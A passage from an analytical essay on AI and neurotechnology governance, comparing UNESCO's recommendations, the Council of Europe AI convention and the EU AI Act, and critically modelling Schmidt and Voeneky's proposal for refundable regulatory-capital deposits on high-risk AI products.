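| Rules for particular sectors | Yes, including education and culture | Yes, including health, work and consumer products | No, general principles |
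| Protection of brain data | Only as personal data | Yes, in detail | Only as personal data |

The similarity doesn't show that Voeneky influenced any of them. UNESCO's members ordered a draft on AI ethics in November 2019, before her article appeared.

The 2021 recommendation addresses states both as users of AI and as lawmakers, which the OECD principles did less clearly. It says that any limit on human rights must be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. It also aims to safeguard the interests of future generations, whereas Voeneky relied on the lifespans of people now alive. It deliberately gives no single definition of AI, because the definition would have to change with the technology. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* reports that the recommendation explicitly bans using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

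All 193 member states adopted the recommendation, according to Figueroa, but the United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The recommendation remains voluntary.

The neurotechnology recommendation is also non-binding, though UNESCO asks companies and research organisations, as well as states, to consider its provisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* (2025). The recommendation covers much more than Voeneky's brief example of brain data. A brochure by three national UNESCO commissions explains that it includes recordings of the nervous system and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. This directly addresses her worry that existing legal categories might miss some of the data that consumer devices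 collect.

Employers may use neurotechnology only if workers freely consent, and only after consulting workers and making the decision jointly with them. These requirements are one concrete form of the participation rights that Voeneky left vague. Schools should not use neurotechnology to boost the performance of healthy children.

The recommendation is less helpful on research by companies. According to the UNESCO brochure, states could protect brain data by requiring either explicit consent or some other legal basis. A state could therefore keep a research exemption like the GDPR's, which Voeneky didn't want private companies to use for brain data. Under such an exemption, the headband company might still get its recordings without asking for consent.

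The Council of Europe's convention is binding, so it goes further than Voeneky proposed. Each party must address the risks from private companies but, unlike with public authorities, may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to them or take other measures. According to the treaty record, Norway declared that it would apply the obligations to companies, the EU said it would do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The convention also exempts most research on systems that nobody can use yet, so it barely addresses the limits on research that Voeneky discusses at length.

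The Council of Europe's convention on AI sets out general principles and, unlike the AI Act, doesn't sort systems into levels of risk. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova doesn't think this necessarily makes the obligations weaker, arguing in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that principles such as transparency and oversight can guide the interpretation of human rights. This is close to what Voeneky wanted from merging ethics with rights.

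The convention does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, and the EU does not count toward the three because it is not a member state. UNESCO's members adopted the 2021 recommendation two years after ordering a draft. Voeneky's choice of a non-binding declaration as the next step looks realistic by comparison, although states may have agreed so quickly because they could ignore the result.

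## Adaptive regulation: deposits, expert review and monitoring

In the last footnote of the 2020 article, Voeneky announces a proposal, written with Schmidt, for preventive rules and incentives that go beyond liability. It appeared in 2022 as a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Schmidt and Vöneky had already set out the same scheme in German in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* (2021).

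Under adaptive regulation, a company that wants to sell a high-risk AI product must first pay money, called regulatory capital, into a fund. The fund pays for any damage the product causes, and the company gets its money back after some years if the product causes none. The scheme is called adaptive because experts set the amount and revise it regularly. "Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence" compares it to the rules that limit risk in banking.

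According to the human rights argument, states must protect people from dangerous products. The deposit is meant to add what this argument lacks, a way to make a company care about damage it could never afford to pay for.

### What permits and lawsuits miss

States can require approval before a product goes on sale, or they can let injured people sue afterwards. "Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence" argues that both approaches have serious faults, even in combination. Companies can get around approval procedures, as the Boeing 737 MAX and the diesel emissions scandal showed. Lawsuits come only after the harm, and a company may decide that a large profit now is worth a small risk of being sued later. The paper's example is the opioid crisis in the United States. A company can also limit what it pays by settling or declaring bankruptcy.

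The chapter repeats Voeneky's complaint that certain risky medical devices need only a consultation where medicines need a permit. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation covers devices that stimulate the brain even if healthy people use them. The authors find the lighter treatment especially hard to justify for such consumer devices, which have no medical benefit to set against the risk. (A consultation isn't the only check, since an independent body must also certify high-risk devices.)

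The law may now move further from what they wanted. The European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device rules on 16 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* describes the revision's purpose as reducing the burden on manufacturers. BioMed Alliance, a group of European medical research societies, warns that parts of the revision could lower safety standards and weaken requirements for clinical evidence. The revision is not yet settled, and the Council of the EU reported that Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027.

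The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Schmidt and Voeneky wrote. They objected mainly that high-risk systems needed no permit. Companies instead had to show that they met the requirements, in some cases through an internal check alone. The draft also had no relevant liability rules and set only upper limits for fines.

The final Act still relies heavily on companies' own assessments. Smuha and Yeung (2025) explain in *The European Union's AI Act* that a company may judge for itself whether a system on the high-risk list is really high-risk. If it decides the system isn't, most of the duties don't apply. The Commission can update the list, but only within eight fixed domains, such as employment and law enforcement.

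Lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and the first harmonised standard came out only in October 2026.

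Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act from the opposite side to Schmidt and Voeneky, arguing that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment merely bought time. Lawmakers changed the timetable before the main high-risk rules had applied, so they had no evidence of how those rules worked. The change therefore wasn't the learning from experience that Schmidt and Voeneky have in mind.

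### The seven steps

Suppose a company wants to sell a headset that uses AI to stimulate the brain and improve concentration. The scheme has seven elements:

1. A law lists the kinds of product that look high-risk at first sight. An independent expert commission then decides whether this headset really is, using data on similar products or, if it is new, test cases.
2. The commission describes how the headset could cause harm, for example by triggering seizures, and estimates how likely each scenario is and how large the losses would be.
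3. It sets the regulatory capital on the basis of these estimates and the company's finances.
4. The company pays the capital into a fund before it starts selling, and the fund compensates injured users.
5. The company collects data on how the headset performs in real use.
6. The company develops a transparent safety test, with a benchmark that the commission sets. It can't enter the market without one.
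7. The commission re-evaluates the headset regularly, perhaps every year, and raises or lowers the capital.

If the headset has caused no damage after a reasonable time, for instance 5 to 10 years, the fund repays the company.

Each company has its own reserve within the fund. If the headset causes more damage than its maker's deposit covers, the maker owes the rest, and other companies' deposits are not used. Lawmakers could instead make the whole fund liable. Voeneky says the state would then have to guarantee that companies whose products proved safe get their deposits back.

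The monitoring step has an obvious weakness, because the company gathers the data that determines the size of its own deposit. Voeneky points out that good data lets a company prove its product safe and get its money back sooner, but this also gives a dishonest company a reason to leave out a few seizures. Carmakers cheated on tests in the diesel scandal, one of Voeneky's examples, so someone independent would have to check the data.

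The scheme can also adapt to what a society wants. A country with an ageing population and poor public transport might allow driverless cars onto the market earlier, as long as deposits cover the damage. "Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence" cites a German Constitutional Court decision on nuclear energy, which allowed the legislature to reassess a technology because public attitudes had changed, even without new facts. Relying on compensation is easier to defend for damaged cars than for deaths, and Voeneky's human rights baseline would presumably limit how much extra danger a majority could accept for everyone.

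The authors would extend the deposit scheme even to autonomous weapons, although they favour a ban. They expect no meaningful treaty soon, and they fear that without a deposit, a state whose weapons unlawfully kill civilians might pay no compensation. They know that others worry a deposit could help justify these weapons, but they think the gap in responsibility is more urgent.

### Why a company may choose the more dangerous product

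A company can't lose more than it owns, so once a loss would bankrupt it, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger the loss is.

The authors express this with a simple model. A company invests an amount w₀. With probability p, all goes well and it ends up with w₀ multiplied by a return r⁺. Otherwise it goes bankrupt and keeps nothing. The investment is therefore worth

EU = p · u(w₀r⁺)

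to the company, where u measures how much it values a given amount of money. The size of the disaster doesn't appear in the formula. If another product has the same p and a higher return when all goes well, the company will prefer it, however much damage it could do.

"Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence" gives no numbers, so these are only an illustration. A company has 100 to invest and can choose between two products, each with a 1% chance of disaster. Product A gains 10 without a disaster and loses 150 with one. Product B gains 20 or loses 10,000. For simplicity, the company values money in proportion to its amount.

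| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth if all goes well | 110 | 120 |
| Wealth after a disaster, without bankruptcy protection | −50 | −9,900 |
| Value to the company, with bankruptcy protection | 108.9 | 118.8 |
| Expected loss that falls on others | 0.5 | 99 |
| Value to the company if it must pay for that loss | 108.4 | 19.8 |

With bankruptcy protection, A is worth 99% of 110 and B is worth 99% of 120, so the company chooses B, even though it is very bad for everyone else. When all losses count, B turns 100 into an average of 19.8, so the company would do better to keep its money.

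The further claim that the choice doesn't depend on the probability of the worst case is true only because both products have the same probability of disaster. If B had a 10% chance of disaster, it would be worth 108 to the company, which would narrowly prefer A. So companies have a reason to avoid frequent bankruptcies, but they ignore how much damage they leave unpaid.

### The formula for the capital

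The authors next make the company pay regulatory capital, ρ. The company now tries to maximise

c(w̄₀ − w₀ − ρ) + E[u(w₁) · 1{w₁ > 0}]

The first part is the money it neither invests nor pays to the regulator, where w̄₀ is what it has at the start and c is how much it values each unit it keeps. The second part is the average of its final wealth, w₁, counting bankruptcy as zero.

Society's total also includes the losses that bankrupt companies leave unpaid, each unit of which costs the public g. This total is highest if the regulator sets

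ρ = (g/c) · P(w₁ < 0) · ES

Here P(w₁ < 0) is the probability of bankruptcy, and ES (expected shortfall) is the average unpaid loss when bankruptcy occurs. Schmidt and Vöneky take this result from work by Acharya and colleagues (2017) on systemic risk in banking.

If g and c are both 1, the capital is 0.5 for A (1% of 50) and 99 for B (1% of 9,900). Subtracting these amounts gives the last row of the table, and the company switches to A.

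As printed, the chapter's definition of ES appears to include the probability of bankruptcy already, so a literal calculation would count that probability twice. B's capital would then be only 0.99, and the company would still choose B. The formula works as intended only if ES means the average loss in the cases where the company goes bankrupt.

### What the refund changes

In the formula, the company pays ρ at the start and never gets it back, but the scheme refunds it if nothing goes wrong. This difference is large enough that the result no longer holds.

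Suppose the company pays a refundable deposit of 99 for product B and the fund pays normal interest. The company loses the deposit only in the 1% of cases where the disaster happens, so the expected cost is about 1. B is worth almost 118 and A almost 109, so the company still chooses B. If the disaster happens, the deposit covers 1% of the 9,900 that the company can't pay.

A refundable deposit of 9,900 would work. Its expected cost of 99 makes A the better choice again, and it would cover the whole unpaid loss. But few investors would lend 9,900 to a company worth 100, so the deposit would amount to a ban. A ban on B would be sensible, given how bad B is for society, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that repayment keeps the barriers to new products low.

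The proposal doesn't specify whether the fund pays interest. If it pays none, losing about 2% a year for five years on the deposit of 99 would be enough to make B less attractive than A. The deposit would then deter the company mainly by tying up its money, and victims would still receive almost no compensation.

The formula therefore supports a non-refundable charge. Such charges could also pay for disasters if companies pooled them. If 100 companies each paid 99 for a product like B, they would raise 9,900, enough to cover the one disaster expected among them. But this would be a kind of compulsory insurance, and the proposal would keep each company's reserve separate. The formula describes a tax, while the proposed fund is a security deposit, which requires a different amount of money.

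### When the experts disagree

Members of the commission will often reach different estimates. The authors suggest a weighted average,

ρ = θρ₁ + (1 − θ)ρ₂, with θ = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the amounts that follow from two experts' estimates, and v₁ and v₂ measure how much each expert's past estimates have varied. Suppose one expert puts B's chance of disaster at 1% and the other at 3%, which gives 99 and 297. If the second expert's record is four times as variable, the first gets a weight of 80%, and the capital is 138.6.

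This method rewards experts with a steady record, and the authors consider it harder to manipulate than taking the highest or lowest figure. But an expert who always estimates half the true risk also has a low variance, and would get a lot of influence unless the commission corrected for the error. Such errors are hard to find when disasters are rare. If a product has a 1% chance of disaster, the commission would need to see about a hundred similar products before it could expect one disaster.

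If nobody can estimate a probability, the proposal includes other mathematical tools, such as methods that work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A cautious regulator could use the highest probability in the range. For B, a range of 1% to 5% would give a capital of up to 495. The result would depend heavily on where the experts set the upper end.

### Total wealth and individual rights

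The formula maximises total wealth and requires an estimate of each risk. This is strange, because a co-author had rejected utilitarianism on the grounds that regulators often can't make such estimates.

The deposit scheme also measures harm in money, so it suits crashes and injuries better than discrimination. If a hiring program discriminates against disabled applicants, courts might award each of them little. The deposit would then be small, and a profitable company could treat it as a business expense.

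The conflict is smaller if the deposit only supplements other rules, as Voeneky intends. Human rights law could forbid the discriminatory program, while the formula would price the remaining risks of lawful products. Voeneky doesn't explain this division, but it fits her claim that the scheme protects both individual rights and the common good.

### Start-ups, experts and timing

Schmidt and Vöneky expect three practical objections. The first is that companies couldn't afford the deposit. They reply that large technology companies can, and that start-ups often run for years on investors' money. They note that Tesla made its first annual profit only in 2020. Investors would also know that the company gets the deposit back if the product is safe. Their reply is persuasive for moderate deposits, but not for one that is 99 times a company's assets.

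The authors say a state could support a product it considers valuable if investors hesitate. But one of their precedents shows that state support can leave the public bearing the largest losses, which the deposit was meant to prevent. In the German version, they note that the state takes over a nuclear operator's liability above 2.5 billion euros.

They prefer deposits to compulsory private insurance partly because insurers may lack the data to price new risks. In Germany, a law on genetic engineering provided for compulsory insurance, but the government never issued the regulation needed to put it into effect. The expert commission would lack the same data, however, so although it could still require a deposit, the amount would not be well-founded.

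The authors are less worried about expert independence than Voeneky was in 2020. They reply that expert commissions already work in drug and biotechnology regulation, that disclosure rules can keep out people with close ties to a company, and that a varied membership prevents bias. Parliament would also set the rules for how the commission appoints its members and makes decisions. These safeguards are reasonable, but they don't solve the problem she raised earlier, that independent AI experts are hard to find. The problem could even be worse here, because the commission would decide how much particular companies must pay.

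One objection is that it is too early to regulate products whose final form nobody knows. The authors answer that because legislation is often slow, states could keep thinking it is too early until it is too late. In 2020 Voeneky had emphasized political will more than any inherent slowness of law. The two views are compatible if parliament passes a general framework once and experts then adjust the details each year.

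Yearly adjustments can't repair a framework that has the wrong categories, though. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended use, which doesn't work well for a model with many possible uses. As the European Parliament explains, the Council and Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, a change that an expert commission couldn't have made by raising a deposit.

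### Extreme risks and evasive companies

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) also recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because regulators know little at first and the technologies keep changing. But it adds that regular updates are not enough when outcomes could be extreme or when people react to the rules, for example by getting around them.

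For extreme outcomes, the paper recommends that regulators first specify what could happen and then plan for it. Schmidt and Voeneky's risk scenarios partly do this. Their yearly review is less useful here, because a product can have a clean record until a disaster happens.

The deposit fails most clearly for superintelligent AI. Voeneky writes that its potential benefits and losses are both beyond any scale, and that companies will therefore try to build it. An unlimited loss would require an unlimited deposit, and no fund could compensate people after human extinction. The deposit is also due only before market entry, not during research and development, so a company could build a dangerous system and use it internally without ever paying it.

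Companies could also avoid the deposit in more ordinary ways. The headset maker might describe its product as a relaxation aid to stay off the high-risk list, or sell it through a subsidiary with almost no assets. The commission takes a company's finances into account, so it could demand a larger deposit from the subsidiary. For risks that people create by evading the rules, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends preparing to cope with harm as well as trying to prevent it. A compensation fund is one way to cope, but if it held each company's deposit separately, it would have no money for the victims of a company that never paid in.
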